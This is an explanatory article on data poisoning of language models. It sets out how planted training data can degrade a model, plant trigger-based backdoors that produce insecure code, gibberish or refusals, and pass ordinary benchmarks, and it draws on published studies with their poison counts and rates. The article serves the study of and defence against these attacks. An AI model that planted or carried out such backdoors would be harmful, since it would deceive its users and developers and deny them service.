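# How Data Poisoning Harms the Integrity and Availability of Language Models

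## What is data poisoning, and what do integrity and availability mean for a language model?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker adds or alters some of this data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to break into the developer's computers or have access to the model, because the developer collects the planted material with the rest of the data and trains the model on it.

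*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, when its inventors misled a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters came next, followed by attacks on malware detectors and image classifiers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, give poisoners a new opportunity because they learn from more text than anyone could read, most of it written by strangers.

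A poisoned language model may perform worse at everything, or it may fail only at one task the attacker chose. Or it may write insecure code, meaning code that runs but contains a weakness someone can exploit, whenever a hidden cue appears in the request. Security specialists would classify these harms under two long-standing categories, integrity and availability. Both terms were developed for files and servers, so applying them to a language model takes some care.

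### Whose text a model learns from

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually follows slightly more likely next time. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

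Poisoning works because this procedure treats trustworthy and planted documents alike. Every document adjusts the model's weights, and if enough of them push the weights in the same direction under the same circumstances, the model learns the pattern. In older systems, people labeled the training examples by hand ("spam", "not spam"), and researchers still distinguish attackers who control the labels from attackers who control only the examples. In pretraining, the next token serves as the label, so whoever writes a document controls both the example and its label.

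Many developers don't release their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes everything about its Olmo models, so we can see who writes the text they learn from. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven parts in the pretraining mix of OLMo 2: general web pages, web pages about mathematics, code from GitHub repositories with permissive licences, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, two collections of academic papers, and a set of mathematical proofs and code. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 4 trillion tokens of this mix. Anyone can put up a web page or open a GitHub repository, and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. The developers kept only the top tenth of the general web pages by an automatic quality score, but that score doesn't measure the author's motives.

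A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training sequence for the next generation of the same family. The model is first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then goes through a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens that favour mathematics, code and question answering, followed by training on long documents. The next stages are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests, and preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favour those that score well.

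The training scores for many models derive from human judgments. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an instalment of the International AI Safety Report, describes how people rate a model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. It adds that such feedback can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically flawed even when nobody has deliberately corrupted it.

Text from outsiders also enters at these later stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which has about 2.1 million examples. Of these, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of the public's conversations with a chatbot, so strangers wrote at least one side of about one in seven examples. Another 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. WildChat also supplies 30,248 of the roughly 150,000 preference pairs. Commercial developers often pay outside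 contractors for such material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that an attacker could become one of these contractors, but acknowledge that researchers have studied the practicality of this route much less than that of poisoning through the open web.

The training stages differ enormously in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and everything after midtraining and long-document training at 45 billion, less than one per cent as much. An attacker who can tamper with the fine-tuning data therefore has far less clean text to compete with. But that data is usually harder to reach, because anyone can publish a web page, while someone generally handles a fine-tuning example before it is used.

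Two related attacks often go by names similar to "data poisoning". In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that a trained model reads. In poisoned retrieval, the attacker plants documents in a store that the system searches before it answers. Both attacks take effect at run time and leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas the effect of poisoned training data stays in the model even after the developer deletes the data.

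### The terms, with an invented example

Suppose a chain of garden shops builds a customer-service assistant by fine-tuning a model on 10,000 sample conversations, which it buys from an agency. Someone at the agency has planted 50 of these conversations, in which the customer mentions a "blue heron" and the assistant recommends one brand of fertiliser, whatever the question was. Each of the 50 is a poisoned sample, and their share of all the training data, here 0.5 per cent, is the poisoning rate. The phrase "blue heron" is the trigger. The model learns a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. A trigger can also be a topic, a date or a style of writing.

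The chain hears a rumour and has the assistant tested. The testers send it 200 questions that contain the phrase, and the fertiliser appears in 184 of the answers, an attack success rate of 92 per cent. They send 200 more without the phrase and get normal answers to 198, a clean accuracy of 99 per cent. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which covers inputs containing something similar to, but distinct from, the trigger. Here the testers might try "grey heron", and the backdoor is precise if the answers don't mention the fertiliser.

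An attacker wants all three figures to be high, because a backdoor meant to survive until someone uses it has to be hidden in a model that passes ordinary tests. Ordinary tests of a garden-shop assistant won't trigger this backdoor, since they don't mention blue herons.

Clean accuracy is a slightly misleading name. In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and measured clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in English, whether or not they were correct. A score of 100 per cent means that the backdoor does not activate without its trigger. Ordinary benchmarks are needed to tell whether the model is still as capable as an unpoisoned one.

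An attack success rate also needs a behaviour that a tester can mark as present or absent. When the attacker's aim is gibberish, researchers often measure perplexity instead, which expresses how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens to which the model gave the probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent prose and very high for random text. Souly and colleagues compare the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger, and count an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

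The poisoning rate is easy to confuse with the number of poisoned samples. In the same study, researchers planted 250 documents in the training data of models of different sizes. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. This was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which had learned from over twenty times as much clean text. The attacker did the same work in both cases. For the backdoors they tried, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents rather than the rate, so diluting the poison in a larger training set would give bigger models little protection.

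The same percentage can also mean very different amounts of text for an attacker to write. Half a per cent of the garden shops' data is 50 short conversations, while half a per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be about 30 billion tokens, or nearly 18 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

### Integrity and availability before language models

Computer security has long centered on the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". A hospital loses confidentiality when a stranger reads a patient's record, integrity when someone changes the blood group in it,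 and availability when the doctor cannot open it.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) applied the concepts of integrity and availability to systems that learn. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that classifies each event in network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. They sorted attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack, such as poisoning, changes what the system learns through its training data, while an exploratory attack only probes the system as it stands. The second is specificity, which they treat as a continuous spectrum from attacks on one particular input to attacks on inputs in general. The third is the kind of security violation, where they distinguish integrity from availability.

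By their definition, an integrity attack gets intrusions past the detector as normal traffic. The attacker wants the detector to stay in use so that its owner still feels protected. An availability attack causes so many false alarms and missed intrusions that the system is "effectively unusable". For instance, the detector might start rejecting legitimate web connections until the administrator gives up and switches it off, which this attacker would welcome.

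Specificity and violation are separate axes, so the scheme covers every combination of the two. One combination consists of causative attacks that make a system "unusable for one person or service". These attacks are important for language models, as a later example will show, although they looked like a corner case in 2006.

The definitions have shifted since. A textbook on eCampusOntario's publishing platform summarises a restatement from 2010, in which integrity attacks raise the number of false negatives (spam that reaches the inbox) and availability attacks raise the number of false positives (good mail in the spam folder). Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 poisoning attack that counts as an availability attack in this sense, in which attackers filled spam with words typical of legitimate mail and a filter that learned from those messages began to discard legitimate mail. The 2010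 definitions suit a system that can make only two kinds of mistake. A language model writes open-ended text and can go wrong in many other ways, so the older definition of availability, based on whether people can still use the system, fits it better.

### What NIST's taxonomy adds

Vassilev and colleagues issued their taxonomy in March 2025, and NIST plans to update it every year. It covers generative systems, including language models. It defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that keeps other people or programs from getting "timely and consistent access" to what a model produces or does. In an integrity violation, the attacker forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that aligns with the attacker's objective". The other two attacker goals are the theft of private information, which takes the place of confidentiality, and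 misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the owner has put on the system.

Poisoning attacks can be divided by what the attacker controls and by what the attack does. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's weights, for example by offering an altered model for download. Availability poisoning typically causes "indiscriminate degradation of the ML model on all samples". Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning produces the attacker's chosen behaviour whenever an input contains a particular pattern. These descriptions were developed for classifiers, and the same names were then applied to attacks on language models.

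Barreno and colleagues' 2006 scheme separates the scope of an attack from the property it breaks, but Vassilev and colleagues tie the two together. They class poisoning that affects all inputs as an attack on availability, and poisoning that affects a few inputs as an attack on integrity. Similarly, their index of attacks on generative AI lists data poisoning in general under both properties, but lists backdoor poisoning separately only under integrity and privacy. They say "typically", and the classification fairly describes most published attacks on classifiers. For language models, however, it leaves no obvious category for a backdoor whose only effect is to stop the model from working, so it is better to keep scope and property separate.

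### Three properties and three harms

For a language model, "integrity" can refer to the training data or to the outputs, and conflating the two causes much confusion. Training data has integrity if nobody has tampered with it, while outputs have integrity if the model gives the answers its developer trained it to give, without somebody else steering them. Availability of the service means that the people who depend on the model can get their work done with it.

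Every poisoning attack breaks the integrity of the training data. A reasonable objection is that some attacks involve no tampering. If an attacker publishes a page on his own website, he hasn't altered anyone else's files. The page is authentic, the developer's copy matches it exactly, and every checksum (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) is correct.

Planted text violates integrity because of the word "improper" in the statutory definition. A developer who collects web pages accepts whatever people wrote for other readers, but has not authorised a stranger to decide how the model will behave, which is what someone who plants a page is trying to do. Checksums guard against changes to a dataset after its contents are fixed, so they cannot help with text that was already poisonous when it arrived. This reading makes integrity depend on the purpose behind a document,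 which nobody can determine from the page alone. A sincere mistake on a web page has the same effect on a model as a planted page with the same wording, so a defender may well see the damage long before anyone can show that there was an attack.

Attacks differ in whether they violate output integrity or availability, but the official wording does not quite separate the two. It describes an integrity violation as output that "aligns with the attacker's objective". Read literally, this covers every successful attack, including one meant to make the model useless. The two are easier to separate by what the user receives. An attack violates output integrity if the user receives a usable-looking answer that the attacker has shaped, and availability if the user receives nothing usable. Users who receive nothing usable know it and can complain or go elsewhere, while those who receive a shaped answer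 are likely to act on it.

The table below sorts the three harms in this way. It leaves out the integrity of the training data because all three break it.

| Harm | Inputs affected | Integrity of outputs | Availability of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is worse in general | All inputs | Weakened: more mistakes, though the attacker chose none of them individually | Broken by degrees, and fully once the model is not worth using |
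| The model fails at one task | Inputs that call for that task | Broken if the answers are wrong but plausible | Broken for that task if the model refuses or produces nonsense |
| The model writes insecure code after a hidden cue | Triggered inputs only | Broken: the code works and carries a planted weakness | Intact for as long as the operator keeps the model running |

General damage is the standard example of an availability attack, but whether it counts as one depends on how severe it is. A model that drops two points on a school-level science test still works for nearly everyone, but one that drops forty does not. Barreno and colleagues set the threshold at "effectively unusable" without saying how much damage that takes, and for a language model it surely depends on the use. A rise in errors that somebody drafting birthday messages would never notice could rule a model out for summarising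 medical notes. The threshold also depends on the alternatives, since people abandon a mediocre model sooner when a good one is easily available.

Failure at a single task can be a loss of either availability or integrity. A translation model that refuses to translate Finnish is unavailable to people who need Finnish. If it translates Finnish fluently but gets the negations wrong, it has lost integrity, which is worse because the service seems to work. Both failures have the same scope, and they may well take the same amount of poisoned data.

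Insecure code after a trigger is the clearest of the three cases because it harms only output integrity. The programmer still gets the code they asked for, and it runs.

### Hard cases

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish only after a trigger is hard to place in the NIST index. The index lists backdoors under integrity, but this one denies service, so researchers call it a denial-of-service backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues also mention poisoned models that give "degenerate outputs" when a query contains a trigger word, but they file them under targeted poisoning, so even the boundary between their categories is not sharp. In the table, this case combines the scope from the bottom row with the broken property from the top row, which is consistent when scope and property are treated as separate questions.

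How much a backdoor reduces availability depends on who supplies the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor attack on a classifier requires control over both the training data and the input at the time of use. If the trigger is a nonsense string that only the attacker knows and types, the model fails only for the attacker. The loss of availability becomes serious when the string appears in documents that other people ask the model to read, or when the trigger is something innocent users type anyway, such as a product name.

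A bank's assistant could work for every customer except one, and politely refuse whenever it is given that customer's name. This fits the 2006 category of a system that is unusable for one person. The measures the bank is likely to track would show no problem, because the assistant responds within a second and satisfies all but one of, say, two million customers. Availability can differ from user to user, so an average over all users can hide a complete outage for a few of them.

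The refusal also raises a question of output integrity. Unlike a server crash, the message "I'm unable to help with this request" looks like a decision, so the customer may conclude that the bank has blocked her account. The attacker has then sent her a false message in the bank's name. The case also blurs the line between the two lower rows of the table. Her name is a trigger because it switches the behaviour on, but serving her is also a task that the model fails at. A trigger that people use in ordinary business is hard to distinguish from a narrowly defined task, and the distinction makes no practical difference to the customer.

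The last case begins as an integrity attack but ends in a loss of availability. A company suspects that its coding assistant contains a backdoor, with a trigger that perhaps one programmer in ten thousand would ever meet. The company cannot find the trigger quickly because, as Souly and colleagues observe, the usual evaluations can miss behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions. So it withdraws the assistant from every programmer, including those who would never have met the trigger. Barreno and colleagues foresaw that an attack might lead an administrator to disable a system, though in their account the reason is visible errors rather than suspicion. A partial precedent is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations with users. Vassilev and colleagues count it as the first real-world poisoning attack and note that the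 chatbot was offline again within about a day.

It seems more useful for the table to mark insecure code only as a loss of integrity, even if the operator responds by withdrawing the model. An operator can switch off any system whose outputs have become untrustworthy, so if withdrawal counted as a loss of availability, the two columns would soon be the same. The table should instead record what the poison does to the model's answers and treat withdrawal as a consequence of the operator's decision. Withdrawal may still be the larger harm, and an attacker may be counting on it. A convincing rumour of poisoning could also lead an operator to withdraw a model whose training data is intact, in which case only availability would suffer.

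## Can poisoned data make a language model worse at everything?

Poisoning is untargeted when the attacker wants the model to do badly on ordinary inputs of all kinds. Such attacks worked well against the small classifiers of the 2000s and 2010s, where a few per cent of planted data could double the error rate or make a filter useless. There is much less evidence that they work against large language models, and a short calculation suggests that a small share of bad documents should do very little harm to a model trained on a huge corpus.

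### Spam filters and film reviews

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe the 2008 attack that used ordinary words in spam to turn a filter against legitimate mail. Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, which learned from its users' mail how strongly each word suggested spam. Its raw score for a word w was

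score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / ( N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w) )

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. Suppose a word appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.17, so the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. If an attacker adds 101 messages that contain the word, and they are correctly labelled as spam, its score rises to 0.69. Most words are rare in anyone's mail, so a hundred attack messages can outweigh all the other training messages that contain them.

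Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When they added 101 messages containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. But the attack messages were so long that, at 2 per cent of the messages, they held 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original messages together. At 1 per cent they must have held about three times as many, which makes the poisoning rate about three quarters when measured in tokens. The filter recorded only whether a word appeared in a message, so the attacker could include all 90,000 words in each one. A language model learns from every token, so an attacker has to supply enough text as well as enough documents.

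The same study describes a defence that trains the filter with and without each incoming message, compares the mistakes on a small validation set, and rejects any message that added unusually many mistakes. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary message and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

That was one attack on one filter. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much damage any attack could do. In their set-up the attacker knows the training method and all n clean examples, and adds a further εn examples. The defender throws out examples that lie too far from the rest and fits a linear classifier to what remains. (Without the first step there is no useful limit, because even one extreme example can sometimes change a linear model arbitrarily.) The loss on an example is never negative, so the loss on the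 clean examples can't exceed the loss on clean and poisoned examples together. This gives an approximate ceiling on the damage:

M = max over D_p of min over θ of (1/n) · L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

D_c is the clean data, D_p is any set of poisoned examples that would pass the outlier check, θ is the classifier, and L is the total loss. The defender picks the classifier with the lowest loss, and the attacker picks the examples that make this lowest loss as high as possible. The ceiling is approximate because it also requires the test data to resemble the training data and the outlier check to do little harm to clean examples.

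The results varied greatly between datasets. On two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, a defender who knew the true average of each class kept the error at 4 per cent or less against every attack the researchers tried, even with poison amounting to 30 per cent of the clean data. On film reviews from IMDB, poison amounting to 3 per cent raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so the attacker had many ways to build examples that looked normal and still misled the classifier. When the defender had to estimate the averages from the poisoned data, the error on the digit task also rose, from 1 per cent to 40 per cent at the highest dose.

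Later work supports both findings. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) attributes the IMDB data's vulnerability partly to how poorly its two classes separate. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes three attacks that got past a broad range of outlier checks and significantly raised the error on the IMDB reviews and a collection of Enron emails.

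Text classifiers were thus easy to damage, but language models may be harder. A linear classifier of this kind has a single weight for each word, so if poison changes the weight of "banana", it affects every review that mentions bananas. A large language model can predict different things in different contexts, so in principle it can learn the poison without letting it affect predictions in other contexts.

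### What an ideal learner would lose

Suppose that a share e of the training documents is poison. Let p(x) be the probability of a document x among clean documents, and q(x) its probability among poisoned ones. The probability of drawing x from the whole corpus is then

m(x) = (1 − e) · p(x) + e · q(x)

An ideal learner, with unlimited data and capacity, ends up giving each document exactly this probability, because that minimises its average loss. Its loss on a document is −ln m(x), measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If it had trained on clean documents alone, its loss would have been −ln p(x). Since q(x) can't be negative, m(x) is at least (1 − e) · p(x), and therefore

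−ln m(x) ≤ −ln p(x) − ln(1 − e)

If a fraction e of all documents is poisoned, the loss on a clean document rises by at most −ln(1 − e), whatever the attacker writes. At e = 1 per cent, the limit is about 0.01 nats for the whole document, which over 1,000 tokens would raise a perplexity of 8 to about 8.00008. Even if half of all documents were poisoned, the limit would be only 0.69 nats per document.

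The ceiling is low because poison and clean text usually look different. The learner has to assign a 1 per cent probability to poison at the start of a document, which accounts for the 0.01 nats, but it can generally distinguish the two within a few words.

The bound covers whole documents, however, and doesn't protect a user who types the opening words himself. Suppose that one document in a million is poisoned and that every poisoned document begins with the same strange phrase, which also begins one clean document in a billion. About a thousand poisoned documents then start with the phrase for every clean one, so an ideal learner given the phrase will expect poison to follow. It will do very badly on the rare clean document that starts this way, but its average performance on clean text will hardly change. A model can therefore have a backdoor and still perform excellently in general,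 which is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that a fixed number of documents can be enough to plant one.

General damage, by contrast, requires poisoning a percentage of the corpus. One per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens. That is about 60 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, and over 200,000 times as much text as their 250 documents contained. The poisoned text also has to pass filtering. OLMo 2's quality filter keeps one page in ten, so if a similar filter accepted an attacker's pages as often as anyone else's, the attacker would have to publish a trillion tokens to get 100 billion accepted. Garbled text would presumably pass less often, and text good enough to pass probably does a model little harm.

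### Where real training departs from the ideal

A real model has a fixed number of weights, and those that store the poison's patterns are not available for anything else. Poison that repeats a single sentence should take up very few weights because it is easy to learn. Varied poison with its own patterns should take up more, and this should harm a small model more than a large one.

Repetition can also make a poisoned document's share of the training larger than its share of the corpus. Developers often repeat good but scarce text several times during training, and any poisoned document in that text is repeated with it.

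The bound is also much weaker if the bad material is scattered inside good documents. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2 models on web text with 5 per cent random noise and defined the mixture over next-token predictions instead of whole documents. If noise can follow any passage, an ideal learner has to allow for it at every token. The bound is then −ln(0.95), or 0.05 nats per token, which would raise perplexity from 8 to 8.4. An attacker can add noise throughout his own pages, but he can't easily add it to everybody else's.

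The training procedure may also be vulnerable. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that their bounds fail for models whose loss is not convex. Such a loss can have valleys other than the lowest one, and an attacker might steer training into a bad valley. Language models have this kind of loss. Training can also diverge, meaning that the loss climbs instead of falling, and calculations about an ideal learner don't cover that case. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) examines this risk using documents from the pretraining mix of Meta's Llama 4. The researchers inserted random tokens into the documents or replaced original tokens with them. Whether training diverged hardly depended on which tokens they drew the noise from. They were studying noise that occurs naturally on the web, such as hash codes, not an attacker who searches for the most disruptive text.

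Real models differ most from the ideal learner in fine-tuning, where one person could write 1 per cent of the garden shops' conversations in a few days. An ideal learner would keep these separate from the clean ones, but a real model has few clean examples from which to learn where the bad pattern stops applying. The bound also assumes that clean and poisoned documents are mixed throughout training. Fine-tuning comes late, so poisoned data there can undo some of what the model learned earlier.

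### Training on junk

The clearest measurements of general decline come from a study of bad data in a late stage of training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four finished models, the largest with 8 billion weights, and trained them further on posts from Twitter, now X. Their main definition of junk was based on a post's length and popularity, regardless of its topic. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. Each set held about 1.2 million tokens, so the junk set contained at least 40,000 posts. Every model was then trained on the same 5,000 instruction examples.

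The researchers also varied the share of junk for Llama 3 8B. The table gives the model's scores on difficult grade-school science questions, which it answered after reasoning step by step, and on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in a long text. The second column is the ceiling from the mixture bound.

| Share of junk | Ceiling, nats per document | Science questions | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
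| No further training on posts | – | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% (control posts only) | 0 | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 69.3 | 80 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 64.1 | 79 |
| 100% | No limit | 57.2 | 71 |

Data that was one-fifth junk barely lowered the scores, and pure junk lowered them the most. These results are compatible with the bound, though the comparison is loose because the bound concerns the loss on clean text and the table shows test scores. The fit is better under the researchers' second definition of junk, for which GPT-4o-mini picked out superficial or sensational posts. Training only on such posts gave a science score of 67.7, compared with 76.6 for the control posts, and replacing a fifth of the junk with control posts raised the score to 77.6.

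Some of the loss came from training on tweets of any kind, since even the long, unpopular control posts lowered the model's score on the science questions by five points. Training on junk also made the model skip its reasoning, which it did in 84 per cent of its failures after training on pure junk. When the researchers separated the two criteria for junk, popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points and shortness alone lowered it by 10. It isn't clear why popularity should matter so much.

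The harm was also hard to reverse. Xing and colleagues trained the damaged model on up to 50,000 instruction examples, containing 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and it still scored 17.3 points below the baseline on the science questions.

The posts in this study were low-quality data, but nobody wrote them to harm a model. The effect was greatest when they made up a whole stage of training. An attacker could easily write 1.2 million tokens, but would then have to get a developer to train on little else just before release. The experiments also covered only one platform and fairly small models.

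Model collapse is a different problem, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose the rarer parts of what people write. Unlike poisoning, it happens without an attacker choosing the data for its effect.

### Poisoned preferences

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) model an attacker who can alter a small part of the preference-tuning data. They used a public dataset that scores answers separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. In 5 per cent of the training pairs, they swapped the better and the worse answer on one of these qualities and added a short, common question to the user's request. They then trained 22 models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, and used a separate model to grade the models' answers.

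When the added question was present, helpfulness fell by between 21 and 58 points, depending on the model. Truthfulness fell by 2 to 20 points, and honesty by less than 12. Across the six Qwen-2.5 models, the drop in helpfulness grew steadily with size, from 36 points in the smallest to 56 in the largest, although this may just be because a model that starts out more helpful can lose more points.

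These are large losses from a small share of the data, but they are the effect of a backdoor. Without the added question, every model's helpfulness stayed within one point of that of a model trained on clean data. That result is the relevant one for untargeted poisoning. It suggests that a model can learn from 5 per cent of reversed preferences and apply what it learned only to requests that carry the trigger. But the attacker had marked the reversed pairs, which made them easy to distinguish from the clean ones. Unmarked reversed pairs would have conflicted with the clean pairs on every request, and Fu and colleagues did not report that case.

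The separation was not always so clear. In a further test with Llama 2 7B and another preference dataset, the poisoned model's helpfulness on requests without the trigger differed from the clean model's by between 9 and 21 points, depending on the training algorithm. The measure gives only the size of the difference, so the poisoned model may have been more or less helpful. An attack meant only to make models mention certain names, such as Tesla, also had side effects. On requests with the trigger, a judge rated the clean Llama 3 8B's answers more helpful than those in the dataset 71 per cent of the time. After poisoning, the figure fell to between 49 and 56 per cent. For Phi-2, a smaller model, it stayed the same or rose.

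None of these studies tested what would happen if someone filled a realistic share of a pretraining corpus with text designed to lower a model's abilities overall. Xing and colleagues measured a general decline without an attacker, and the two studies of random noise also concern accidental damage. Fu and colleagues modelled an attacker, but the damage appeared mostly when a trigger was present.

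Such an attacker may well be able to do more harm than accidental junk does. In Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments, adding copies of clean examples with the wrong label did little harm, while adding examples chosen by optimisation did a lot. Vassilev and colleagues also note that wrong labels may have to make up a large percentage of the data to make a classifier useless, but that the stronger, optimised attacks may require access to the model and its training data. Someone who puts pages on the web before a language model exists has access to neither, and would have to hope that text that damages a smaller model also damages the real one.

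### What the developer would see

During pretraining, developers track the validation loss, which is the model's loss on text held back from training, and run benchmarks on checkpoints, the saved copies of the model. A general decline shows up in both, so a developer is more likely to notice it before release than the other two harms. Vassilev and colleagues say that availability poisoning of classifiers also usually shows up in standard performance measures, because the drop is large. They consider it better to prevent the problem than to discover it at that stage. For a large language model, late discovery is expensive because the developer has already paid for the training.

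The validation text has to come from a source the attacker couldn't reach. If the developer holds back a random sample of a poisoned corpus, the sample also contains poison, which the model predicts well because it trained on similar text. The average loss could then look normal, or better than normal if the poison is repetitive, while performance on clean text gets worse. A fixed set of trusted documents avoids this problem.

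A small decline is harder to recognise as poisoning, because half a point on a benchmark could also come from a changed filter, a different mix of sources or chance. But damage this small hardly makes the model less available. An attacker who does enough damage to make the model useless will probably be noticed. That may not matter to people who want to spoil training data as a protest, since a developer who has to repeat a training run has already lost time and money.

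Benchmarks give much less protection when the damage appears only in response to a trigger. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts Fu and colleagues' training method and poisons 10 per cent of the preference pairs so that the model takes a negative view of AI whenever it comes up. In both models tested, the unwanted behaviour became more common on new prompts, but the score on a benchmark for the same kind of data still rose, so a developer relying on that score would have kept the poisoned pairs.

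## Can a hidden trigger make a model useless on demand?

The trigger of a denial-of-service backdoor can make a model write gibberish or keep writing until the system cuts it off. Researchers have produced both effects in language models, and the gibberish took far less poisoned data than they first assumed.

Such an attack could also come from someone who isn't a criminal, such as a website owner who objects to AI systems using his pages. He could put the trigger in the pages so that an assistant that retrieves one breaks down instead of summarising it.

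### A budget of one token in a thousand

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such a backdoor in a finished chatbot. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. They assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of that text, or 100 million tokens. The poisoned documents imitated chats in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with random characters.

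After fine-tuning the models into chatbots in the usual way, the researchers added the trigger to ordinary instructions. They counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate model was above 100. The poisoned models gave gibberish in up to 100 per cent of cases, but without the trigger they did so no more often than unpoisoned models.

Zhang and colleagues tried three other attacks at the same dose. The first made the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private material. In models with more than a billion weights, this attack revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written request did in clean models. The second used no trigger and biased the model's comparisons, so that it favoured one brand of printer or got wrong which of two rivers was longer. The third was meant to switch off the model's safety training, but the trigger did not make harmful answers measurably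 more common. Instead, it often made the answers incoherent, which amounts to a crude denial of service. The researchers suspect that their models had trained too little to learn the more complicated pattern, and incoherence may be the easiest behaviour to teach.

The 0.1 per cent was an assumption about how much of the training data an attacker could poison, but the gibberish attack worked about as well at 0.01 per cent and still clearly worked at 0.001 per cent, or a million tokens. Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment could not show whether the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned data or the absolute amount.

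### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, separated them by changing the amount of clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into each of these eight combinations and trained every version with three different random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

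Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger, and a run of random tokens. To test the effect, the researchers had a model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger. They set the threshold at an average perplexity increase of 50 because text at that level is noticeably degraded. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it at any point in pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

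The table shows approximate perplexities for the models trained on 20 tokens per weight. The values are read from charts in Anthropic's account of the study, which plot perplexity during training.

| Poisoned documents | Perplexity begins to rise | Increase at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never | Near zero |
| 250 | After 45 to 75% of training | 240 for the smallest model, 400 to 500 for the others |
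| 500 | After 20 to 25% of training | 355 to 460 |

The exact threshold hardly matters, because the results were either near zero or above 200. But unlike Zhang and colleagues' measure, an average over 300 excerpts doesn't show how many of the continuations were gibberish.

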